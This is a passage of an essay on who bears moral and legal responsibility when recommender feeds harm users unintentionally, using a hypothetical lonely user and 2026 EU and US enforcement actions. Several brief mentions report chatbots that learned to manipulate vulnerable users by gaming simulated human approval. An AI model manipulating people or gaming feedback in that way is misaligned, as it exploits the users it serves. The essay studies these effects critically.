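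One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns from traffic patterns how to keep waiting times short. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias argues that the manufacturer couldn't have predicted or prevented this, because the system had adapted to the building by then. He adds that a system that learns by trial and error must make some errors. He concludes that it would be unjust to blame anyone, and that giving up such machines isn't realistic.

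This conclusion depends on how one describes the harm. The manufacturer could predict that a system built to minimise the average wait would sometimes make someone wait a very long time, even if it couldn't predict that the system would strand this man on this day. It could therefore have set a maximum wait. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors, but a driver who ignores red lights is to blame for hitting a pedestrian even though he couldn't have known which pedestrian it would be.

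*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that people keep control because they choose whether to switch the machine on. Its example is a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. This argument addresses control better than knowledge, since someone who presses a button with no reason to expect harm seems blameless. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) holds that a responsibility gap exists only if the machine itself has some kind of agency, and that no current system does. On its view, bad advice that nobody could have anticipated from a system is no more mysterious than a patient's unforeseeable allergic reaction to a drug. That seems right, but it leaves open which effects of a feed are unforeseeable.

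*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias discusses only culpability. It describes three other gaps. People may be unable to explain their actions to each other, public bodies may be unable to explain their decisions to citizens, and designers may be unaware of their duty to prevent harm or unmotivated to fulfil it, as when an engineer thinks only about prediction accuracy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn that people who can regularly escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm.

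Many people are willing to blame the machine. In an experiment based on publicised AI failures, reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), participants attributed more wrongness to the AI when the failure involved a moral violation, but no more to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recalls that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a bullet for a shooting. The bullet helps to cause the death, but it has no intentions. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when users see a system as an agent, they may stop holding people accountable.

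### Many hands

Responsibility was hard to assign in large organisations long before machine learning. In 1980, Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* called this "the problem of many hands", because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to say who is responsible for them. Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996 and later, with Cooper and others, to machine learning. In Nora's case, one team may have chosen viewing time as the objective, another prepared the data, another trained the model and another ran the tests. Some of the code may come from a different company. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider tracing such harms a technical problem that people can solve. For instance, the company could undo one change at a time and see when the sad videos disappear.

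One response is to hold only the organisation responsible. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objects that this treats careless and careful members alike. He thinks we can blame individuals more often than people suppose, if we reject some familiar excuses, such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excused an employee, it would also excuse anyone who might have replaced her, and no one would be responsible. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. It may be easy to identify who launched a new version without checking which users it kept awake, even if no one can say who caused "harm to lonely users".

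A formal result suggests that some division of blame is hard to avoid. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees about groups that judge options, such as job candidates, on several criteria. A group's procedure must be a dictatorship if it always makes someone responsible for the outcome and never makes different people responsible for different features of it. Companies differ from hiring committees, but the result makes it seem reasonable to accept divided responsibility in order to avoid both dictatorship and outcomes for which nobody is responsible.

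Even so, Thompson accepts that the harm may be greater than all the individual faults combined. He therefore wants organisations to appoint overseers to watch for structural defects and correct them, so that it is clear whom to blame if defects go uncorrected. The overseers must be independent and also know the organisation well, but these requirements conflict because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it.

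### Four situations called accidents

"Nobody intended it" can describe at least four situations. The company may have been unable to foresee the effect, or it may have been able to but didn't. It may have suspected the effect and not checked. Or it may have known about the effect and kept the feature anyway.

Suppose an executive at Nora's video app judges each team's success by viewing time. An engineer changes how the ranking model handles videos that people watch after midnight. The new version increases viewing time in a two-week A/B test, and the product manager launches it. Over the next few months, lonely users see more sad videos and stay up later. What the executive, the engineer, the product manager and the company owe depends on what they knew or could have known.

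Perhaps nobody could have foreseen an unintended effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment in which something like this happened. A "sleep reminder" campaign meant to reduce late-night use of a large short-video platform increased both late-night and total use. It would be harsh to blame anyone for that, since the campaign had changed the ranking of only about 0.25% of the videos recommended each day to the users concerned.

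If the change to Nora's feed was equally surprising, the people involved still have duties once they find out. The engineer should explain honestly what he changed, and the product manager should withdraw the new version until they understand it. The executive should make sure other teams learn of the problem. The company should tell the affected users and arguably compensate them, since it earned money from the extra viewing. Once such effects are known, a company that runs a sleep reminder without checking whether people sleep can no longer claim that nobody could have known. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that as tools improve, "bugs" that once seemed inevitable come to look negligent.

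In the case of sad videos, the company probably could have foreseen the effect. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) gives auditors the example of a risk that a "For You" feed will show a young adult in a personal crisis too many videos about self-harm. That is close to what happens to Nora. Thompson says that an executive is responsible for a subordinate's mistake if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if she didn't foresee that particular one. The executive deserves most of the blame, because she rewarded viewing time and set up no check on where it came from. The product manager should at least have asked which users accounted for the increase. The engineer may reasonably have assumed that someone else would check, but he should have said what he hadn't tested. The company owes the users a remedy and a better launch procedure.

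Now suppose the engineer notices that most of the extra minutes come between one and four in the morning, from people who rarely message anyone. He proposes a study. The product manager says it can wait until after the launch, and the executive never approves the money. The engineer has done most of what he should, though he ought to raise the matter again. The product manager should have delayed the launch or limited it to a few users. The executive can't plead ignorance, because Thompson allows that excuse only when the ignorance is neither deliberate nor negligent. She is risking other people's sleep, which makes her much like the reckless manipulators in Baron's account. The company owes its users the study and should pause the feature until it has the results.

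Finally, suppose the company does the study, confirms the effect and keeps the new version because removing it would reduce viewing time by 1%. The effect began by accident, but it now continues because the executive has chosen to let it, even if she sincerely regrets it. Keeping a feature with a known harm isn't always wrong. Drug companies sell medicines with serious side effects, but those medicines are supposed to benefit the patients who take the risk, and the packet warns them. The executive is weighing Nora's sleep against the company's revenue without Nora's knowledge. The company should either remove the feature or disclose the harm and show that users gain enough to justify it. The product manager and the engineer should press for this and refuse to extend the feature, though the engineer may have less power and more to lose. If they fail, they may have reason to tell someone outside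 the company.

Moral responsibility can be hard to judge in real cases. In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. According to court filings described in Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), these people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then cancelled further work. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. A spokesman quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* called the study a pilot within a larger project, and said it showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

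Meta knew about a harm if the study was sound, and had a reason to run a better study if it wasn't. Its defence therefore depends on the research that followed. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that, according to unredacted documents, Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its effect on teenagers' health. That would mean Meta suspected harm and did not investigate it.

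The Nielsen study concerned Facebook as a whole, so it provides little evidence about its ranking. Another allegation in the filings is closer to Nora's case. Jacobs, in *Meta shut down an internal study*, reports the claim that algorithms designed to engage teenagers spread material linked to eating disorders, and that the company gave low priority to its safety engineers' attempts to reduce the risk. Kerr (2026), in *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*, reports that lawyers for 29 states accused Meta at a trial in August 2026 of covering up research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers. These are accusations by Meta's opponents, and Meta says they rely on selective quotation.

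### Whether platforms have a duty to look

If a company were blameworthy only for the harms it knew about, it could usually avoid blame by not looking for them. Meta's critics could quote its research on Facebook only because Meta had done that research. A duty to look for harms removes the advantage of staying ignorant.

The argument for a duty to check for unintended manipulation starts from what engineers already know about optimisation. Simulated recommenders have learned to polarise users, chatbots have learned to exploit a vulnerable minority, and Facebook rewarded anger by giving posts points for comments. Someone who optimises a feed for viewing time therefore has reason to expect that it may end up exploiting people, even if she can't say how. If she doesn't check, she may be at fault for not knowing. *Accountability Infrastructure* (2023) treats unexpected effects on users as a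 sign that a platform has failed to understand its own interventions. Outsiders can rarely check for these effects on the platform's behalf. Carroll and colleagues think that precautions against unintended manipulation are probably warranted even without reliable ways to measure it.

One objection is that nobody can look for everything. A company that tests a harmless new version for 100 kinds of harm, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, should expect about five false alarms. The company can know that optimisation can go wrong without knowing which harms to look for, and the simulations depended on rules that may not hold for real people. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) adds that a recommender's effects are difficult to separate from those of other design choices, such as how an app displays its content.

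These objections count against a duty to find every harm, but not against a duty to look for likely ones. Suppose the new version makes lonely users, who are 2% of all users, watch for 30 minutes longer each night and affects nobody else. Average viewing then rises by 0.6 minutes. If nightly viewing has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, a test needs about 157,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A large platform can easily run such a test, but the company will count the rise as a success. A test on lonely users alone needs only about 63 in each group. To find those 126 users, the company would have to ask about 6,300 people whether they were lonely, and then ask those who said yes how they were sleeping.

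Privacy is a more serious problem. A company that knows which users are lonely can protect them, but can also sell that information to advertisers. It could reduce the risk by surveying volunteers and keeping their answers away from the ranking and advertising systems. A small forum with a few thousand members and a simple feed probably owes its users much less. The duty seems strongest for a company that has great influence over its users, already runs large experiments and has been warned of a specific danger.

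### Blaming the business model

Some critics think it is a mistake to blame engineers and executives, because they are responding to commercial pressure. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024) observes that social media companies often maximise engagement to keep users, sell advertising and grow. Genovesi, Kaesling and Robbins, in *Recommender Systems*, cite Shoshana Zuboff's description of "surveillance capitalism", in which companies use records of people's behaviour to predict what they will do next. They add that companies often leave people no choice but to consent if they want to use a service. On this view, an executive who made her feed less compelling would lose users to a competitor, and her shareholders would replace her with someone less scrupulous.

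This may explain her behaviour, but as an excuse it amounts to every company in the industry saying that another would have done the same. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose his ship. The captain still chose between these options, even though he didn't create them. Platforms also seem to have had better options than the excuse implies. Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions and YouTube demoted tabloid videos, apparently without any drop in use.

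Sometimes the harmful version is more profitable, and a company that gives it up alone may just lose its users to a worse app. In such cases, the critics are right that replacing an executive won't solve the problem. Legislators, investors and advertisers share responsibility for the conditions in which she works. But she can still support rules that would also bind her competitors, and she is to blame if she lobbies against such rules and then uses competition as an excuse.

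### What users are responsible for

Users also have some responsibility, because they choose what to watch and when to stop. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that recommenders spare people from sorting through an overwhelming number of options and may help them choose in line with their own interests. They also think it is naive to imagine a self free from outside influence. If they are right, a feed doesn't wrong people merely by influencing them.

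A feed may also reflect existing demand. Most of the extremist viewing in Chen and colleagues' study came from subscribers, and many participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were content with the time they spent on their phones. If Nora's neighbour happily stays up late watching cookery videos, the company isn't to blame for his being tired the next day.

Curbing a feed's influence can also harm users. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* argues that it is too narrow to consider only recommenders' harms and not their benefits. If a company stops showing sad videos to lonely people, a widower who finds comfort in those videos loses them. The company may also have to guess who is lonely, and it will sometimes be wrong. A company that looks for harm should therefore also consider what users would lose from the remedy.

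A user's responsibility depends on control and knowledge, just as an engineer's does. Nora has some control, because she can close the app. But she doesn't know that the videos she is shown have been getting sadder, and she has never seen the results of an A/B test. A company that says it couldn't have known what its own feed was doing can hardly expect her to have known. Her share of responsibility also doesn't reduce the company's.

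According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, respondents in one study held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. The paper also cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system takes too much of the blame when the system fails. With a recommender, that person is usually the user.

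## How law assigns liability without proof of intent

How much blame the executive at Nora's video app deserves depends on what she knew. A court or regulator usually has to decide only whether the company must pay or change its feed, and it can often do so without finding that anyone wanted the harm, just as drivers have to pay for collisions they didn't intend.

Laws differ in what somebody has to prove before a company is liable. These are the main standards, applied to Nora's feed:

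| What must be proved | What this would mean for Nora's feed |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Someone at the company wanted to get round lonely people's judgement |
| Knowledge | Someone knew the feed was doing this |
| Lack of care | A careful company would have checked for the effect or reduced it |
| Effect | The feed does this, or is likely to |

Some laws require proof of neither purpose nor effect. They restrict a particular feature, such as autoplay, and a company breaks them by offering that feature in a forbidden way, even if it hasn't harmed the user in question. A single law can also require purpose on one point and only an effect on another, so its exact wording matters.

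### The duty to look for risks

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its Articles 34 and 35 apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt explain in Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), Article 34 requires these platforms to assess every year the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their service. The risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as changing the recommender system.

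Both articles apply regardless of why a harmful effect came about. If Nora's app were large enough, the company would have to look for the effect of its sad videos whether or not anybody had wanted it. The word "foreseeable" seems to exclude complete surprises, but "actual" covers them once they have happened, so the company would have to include the effect in a later assessment even if it could not have predicted it.

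A platform that assesses a risk properly and takes effective measures can comply with both articles even if some users still come to harm. The standard is therefore closer to lack of care than to effect alone. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, slightly oversimplified it when she told the press that the Act "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

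The Commission, which enforces these articles against the largest platforms, first applied them to addictive design in February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender could harm users. It had also disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. The Commission thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender.

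In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) adds that Meta had disregarded how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. This is closer to the subject of the earlier sections because it concerns what a company optimises as well as how its interface works. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

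In May 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the risks to children online "are not accidental" but result from business models that treat children's attention as a commodity (Malay Mail, 2026). She may be right, but the Commission doesn't have to prove it, because a platform whose engineers meant no harm would have the same duties under Articles 34 and 35.

### Viewing time on TikTok's "For You" feed

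The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (6 November 2026) concerns what it calls the "rabbit hole effect". The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more videos of that type the feed recommends. This can harm users, especially minors and vulnerable adults, when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, summarises the Commission's reasoning. TikTok's recommender personalises the feed based on engagement, such as watching and liking. If a user repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the system treats this as a sign of interest and serves more of them. Repeated exposure may then increase the user's sadness or anxiety, lower their self-esteem, or worsen an existing eating disorder.

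The Commission accepts that TikTok has safeguards, but finds them ineffective. TikTok's measures to diversify the feed don't sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos. Pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough either, because the recommender gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's request to see less of something.

For example, suppose a feed gives a topic one point for every minute a user watches it and subtracts five points each time she presses "not interested". One night Nora watches sad videos for 40 minutes and presses the button twice. The topic gains 40 points and loses 10, so the feed will show her more sad videos the next night. The system has a record of her two requests for fewer, but her viewing time outweighs them.

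Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* quotes the Commission asking TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop basing recommendations on viewing time, make its controls easier to find and use, and regularly test its algorithm. Regular testing resembles the duty to look for harm, which the previous section defended on moral grounds.

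The request to drop viewing time is the most radical, but its scope is unclear. A recommender can use viewing time as an input, by recording which videos Nora watched to the end. It can also use viewing time as its objective, by ranking videos according to how long it predicts she will watch them. The company can also use viewing time to choose between versions of the feed, by keeping whichever scores highest on it in A/B tests. A ban on viewing time as an "indicator to recommend content" plainly covers the input and probably covers the prediction. Whether it covers the tests is less clear, so the company might go on using them to select for viewing time after the ranking model had stopped using it.

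TikTok rejects the findings. It told Reuters that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that misrepresent its platform's architecture, and that it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. The two sides disagree about how the recommender works and how well the controls work. TikTok hasn't needed to argue that it meant no harm, because the Commission's case doesn't depend on intent. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because TikTok, unlike X, has not published its feed's weights.

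The findings are preliminary. TikTok can respond, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before making a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. The Commission had not announced a final decision by mid-November 2026.

### What TikTok had already foreseen

If accused under Article 34, TikTok would find it difficult to argue that nobody could have predicted the effect. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the risk assessment that the company published for 2025. In it, TikTok includes a section on what it calls "Concentrated Content" and acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that watching such content repeatedly may harm their well-being even if every video complies with the rules.

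However, a regulator can learn little about this risk from TikTok's assessment. TikTok rates it only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok rates the whole category "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. Isola points out that this makes it hard to see how TikTok assessed the recommender's own contribution, which Article 34 specifically requires it to consider. For adults, TikTok writes that risks may arise from "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which attributes those risks to the users.

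TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos. The company doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates. To support the lower rating, it cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion is for videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals isn't evidence of whether it works. Likewise, Isola says TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by what happens to their feeds afterwards.

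A more informative test would be to count how many of the next 50 videos are on the same theme after users watch one video about sadness, with and without dispersion. If the average fell only from 20 to 18, the safeguard would achieve little. TikTok could run this test without knowing anyone's state of mind, but it would have to ask users to find out whether the repetition made them sadder.

### Whether the duty is too vague

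Julian Morgan objects in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act are too vague to support the Commission's demands. Under European law, an authority may punish someone only for breaking a rule that was clear and foreseeable enough at the time. The Act doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll, autoplay or engagement optimisation. A platform can argue that nobody could have worked out from a duty to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" that autoplay must be off by default.

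Morgan thinks the underlying harm is serious but objects to the method. Article 35 lets the Commission issue guidelines on particular risks after public consultation, but it hasn't done so for addictive design. It has issued guidelines on minors under Article 28, which requires a high level of safety for them. Lievens and her co-authors explain that, under those guidelines, platforms should turn autoplay and push notifications off by default for minors and not expose them to endless scrolling.

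The objection has force when the Commission treats one specific design, such as autoplay that is off by default, as the only acceptable measure for adults. It has less force against the charge that TikTok didn't assess its recommender properly. The Act names recommender systems, and TikTok had identified the risk from repeated content, so it could have known it had to measure the repetition. A company can't expect the law to list in advance every harmful pattern a recommender might learn, since its own engineers can't list them either. If lawmakers want to cover effects that nobody planned, they probably have to accept some vagueness and reduce it with guidelines.

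A court may not rule on this for years. In the Commission's case against X, the final decision came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, the decision on TikTok's addictive design would come in July 2027, the one on Meta in December 2027 and the one on the "For You" feed in April 2028. The companies could then appeal. Morgan expects the Commission to use the findings to negotiate changes in the meantime. Negotiated changes could help users sooner but would leave the meaning of Articles 34 and 35 unsettled.

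### "Purposefully" manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act contains a ban on manipulation that seems at first to require intent. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour. It has four parts:

- The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
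- It does so "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

"Purposefully" describes the technique, but the distortion can be either "the objective, or the effect" of using it. So a company that deliberately uses a manipulative technique can't avoid liability by showing that it didn't mean to distort anyone's decisions. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, adds that no one needs to have intended the significant harm.

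The ban is difficult to apply to a technique that nobody chose. On a strict reading, it covers only techniques that a person meant to be manipulative. Nora's feed would then fall outside it, because its engineers meant only to predict viewing time. The Commission's 2025 guidelines are broader and include techniques that are designed, or that objectively aim, to influence behaviour in ways that undermine people's autonomy. The Commission also recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or by gaming human feedback, without its provider wanting this. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to manipulate in much the same way.

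Under the broader reading, "purposefully" would still exclude accidents, such as the very sad video that Nora saw in a random trial. A technique could count as purposeful, as it could under Pepp and colleagues' condition for manipulation, because training selected it for its effect, even if nobody planned it. This seems the better reading of a law about systems that learn, although the guidelines don't bind courts and a judge may prefer the ordinary meaning of the word.

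Nora might still lose on the other parts. She would need to show that the feed appreciably impaired her ability to decide, and that losing sleep and company is significant harm. The neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), doesn't contain the word "purposefully". It covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, again with distortion as "the objective, or the effect", but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Extreme poverty is a typical example of such a situation, but it is doubtful that having no friends in a new city would qualify.

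### Aim and effect in the Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10(1) would ban traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour.

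This wording defines the ban by likely effect, so an authority wouldn't have to prove that anyone planned to mislead people, or even that a particular person was misled. The wording comes from Article 25(1) of the Digital Services Act, which covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface.

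Two doubts remain about whether it would cover Nora's feed. A lawyer for the company could say that the interface consists of the buttons and screens around the videos, not the order of the videos. He could also use Baron's argument that nobody can manipulate without intending to, which would make intent part of the test again. This second argument would help him less because the ban also covers other ways of distorting economic behaviour. Nora hasn't bought anything, but according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), Article 3(3) would make continuing to use a service a commercial decision. A feed that keeps her watching against her better judgement might therefore distort such a decision.

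The proposal treats particular addictive features differently. Infobae's *La Unión Europea propuso que los usuarios puedan apagar el desplazamiento infinito* (2026) lists four that users could switch off, separately or all at once:

- autoplay without effective pauses
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity
- rewards or penalties that depend on how often someone uses the service
- insistent messages in which a chatbot simulates a personal relationship

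If a company failed to offer the switch, an authority wouldn't have to show that this was likely to affect anyone's decisions. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* notes that a breach of these rules would be unfair in itself, which would remove the case-by-case assessment that has slowed enforcement. The authority also wouldn't have to argue about what the designers intended.

But the company could keep using the four features as long as it provided a switch to turn them off. The ranking is also not one of the four. If Nora turned off autoplay, she would have to tap to see the next video, but the system would still have chosen a sad one.

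Critics of the opt-out think it leaves too much to users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares it to cookie banners, which companies made so tedious that people blamed the privacy rules. According to her, the Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet 58% of the respondents to its consultation who supported action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. She also fears that a company accused of manipulation under the general ban might use the opt-out as a defence.

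Several members of the European Parliament agree. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt says the apps are designed to undermine the choice that the switch depends on, and Kim van Sparrentak calls the opt-out a "historic mistake". Van Brempt's group wants non-personalised recommendations to be the default, which would also affect the ranking.

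The Commission's best defence is that people differ. Many participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were content with their phone use, and an opt-out leaves such people alone. But an opt-in would also give them what they want after a few taps. The disagreement is about what should happen to people who never open the settings, likely including Nora.

Some of the proposal's other rules depend on what the trader knows. For example, traders couldn't target adverts using profiles of people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. They wouldn't have to collect more data to find out who is a minor, which protects privacy but also means that a trader who knows less has fewer duties.

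Vulnerable adults are harder to define. The 2005 directive refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The proposal would replace this with disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the change because it recognises that circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied, since exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. A court might not consider Nora's loneliness grave, even though her feed exploited it.

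### Negligence in California

In the United States, the main test so far has come from negligence, an old and general rule. A company is negligent if it owed someone reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused harm. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to harm her, or even knew what was happening, if a reasonable company would have known.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury applied this rule to Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. Dagens PS's *EU vill minska mobilberoendet*, an article in a Swedish business publication, says that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and is now 20. The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent by ten votes to two. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta must pay 70%. TikTok had settled before the trial. Meta and Google said they would appeal.

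Meta's share is $4.2 million, roughly what the company took in every 11 minutes in 2025, when its revenue was about $201 billion. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act would be about $12 billion. The verdict matters more as a guide to the many similar claims against the same companies, since lawyers chose the case partly to see how juries would respond.

However, the award included punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. California allows them only if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A company can act with malice in this sense without wishing to hurt anyone, if it knows of a danger and consciously disregards it in a despicable way. The jury must therefore have thought that the companies' conduct was worse than carelessness. This makes the case more like the previous section's executive who learns of a harm and keeps the feature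 than the one who fails to foresee it.

Internal company documents, like those from this trial, can support a finding of negligence if they show that staff had noticed a danger, because they help to prove that the company should have acted. If they show that managers understood the danger and went ahead anyway, they also support punitive damages. A company that never studied its users could still be negligent, because a reasonable company would have looked. But it could more easily contest punitive damages, so ignorance still offers some legal protection.

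The verdict also covers addictive features in general, so it doesn't show how a jury would decide a case about ranking alone. If Nora sued, she would have to prove that the choice of videos, and not just autoplay or the move to a new city, was a substantial cause of her harm. The company would point out that she was lonely before she opened the app. To answer that, she would need evidence such as the company's own comparison of lonely users on the old and new versions of the feed, which she couldn't obtain if nobody had made it.

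New Mexico sued Meta under a different law, its Unfair Practices Act, which covers false or misleading statements "knowingly made" in selling goods or services. A jury there also found against the company in March 2026. Under a law like this, a company can be liable for what it tells people about an effect that began by accident. If the managers of Nora's app learned about the sad videos and kept advertising the feed as good for lonely people, they would be knowingly making a false claim about an effect they hadn't intended.

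Other cases have ended without a judgment on these questions. According to Dagens PS, Meta settled with 29 states in August 2026 and agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram. This limit is on by default, unlike the switch in the Digital Fairness Act. A settlement doesn't establish that a company was negligent, and it gives other courts no ruling to follow.

### Recommendations and Section 230

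American plaintiffs also have to overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. If someone defames you on Facebook, you can sue the author, but usually not Facebook.

Plaintiffs answer that they are suing over the design of the service, not over any post. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in *Lemmon v. Snap* in 2021. Parents argued that a Snapchat filter displaying users' speed had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast before a fatal crash. The court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap because the claim concerned Snapchat's own filter. In 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, the judge in charge of the California social media cases, allowed the negligence claims to proceed on similar grounds.

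The distinction is easy to apply to autoplay or notifications, which work the same way whatever the videos contain, but harder to apply to ranking. Nora's complaint that the system picked sad videos depends on both the system's choice and what other users posted. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protects a platform when its algorithms match users with other people's posts. The court reasoned that arranging and distributing material is part of what publishers do.

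A different appeals court, in Philadelphia, reached the opposite conclusion in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok recommended to her. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression. Section 230 protects companies only from liability for other people's words, so it didn't bar the claim. On this view, a company can be liable for a recommendation that no employee saw, though a claimant would still have to prove negligence or meet some other standard for liability.

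California has also tried to regulate feeds directly with SB 976, a 2024 law that restricts "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. With some exceptions, a feed counts as addictive if it chooses or orders posts using information associated with the user or her device. The definition can therefore cover a feed even if no one is addicted to it and no one intended addiction. In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand while the industry's challenge continued. In November 2026 Google, Meta and TikTok sued to stop a newer California law that bans giving under-16s access to potentially "addictive features", as Engadget reports.

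### The free-speech objection

Companies object that these rules punish them for speech. Newspaper editors also choose and order other people's words, and the First Amendment protects them even if readers would be happier with a different front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that it can also protect platforms when they compile a feed according to their own standards. If juries can award damages because a feed made someone sad, a cautious platform may stop recommending anything sad, which would hurt the people who make such videos and those who find comfort in them.

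The usual reply is that a rule about design needn't concern anyone's message. A night-time break interrupts a cookery video and a political speech equally, and a limit on notifications doesn't depend on what they are about. Negligence is also a general rule that binds shopkeepers and drivers as well as publishers. This argument works well for features like autoplay, but less well for rabbit holes. The Commission objects to repeated videos about sadness or body image, not to repetition itself. An American regulator making the same complaint would have to explain why the government was treating lawful videos on some subjects as more dangerous than those on others. A rule against using viewing time to recommend videos would be easier to defend, because it would apply to every subject.

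Another reply concerns intent. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court expressly left open the case of feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". An editor who puts a story on the front page has decided that it belongs there, but nobody at Nora's app decided that she should see sad videos, so it is hard to say whose opinion her feed expresses. For the same reason, X may have made its feed harder to defend as editorial judgement by giving up hand-written ranking rules.

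The companies can answer that people chose the objective, and that an editor who prints whatever sells is still protected. That is a fair point about the objective, but it is less convincing about what the system then learned if the company's defence to the negligence claim is that nobody knew about it. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a company may deliberately publish a feed without knowing everything it does to people. But the less anyone at the company knew about why the sad videos were there, the less reason a judge has to treat them as something the company wanted to express.

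## Ways to prevent unintended manipulation and how well they work

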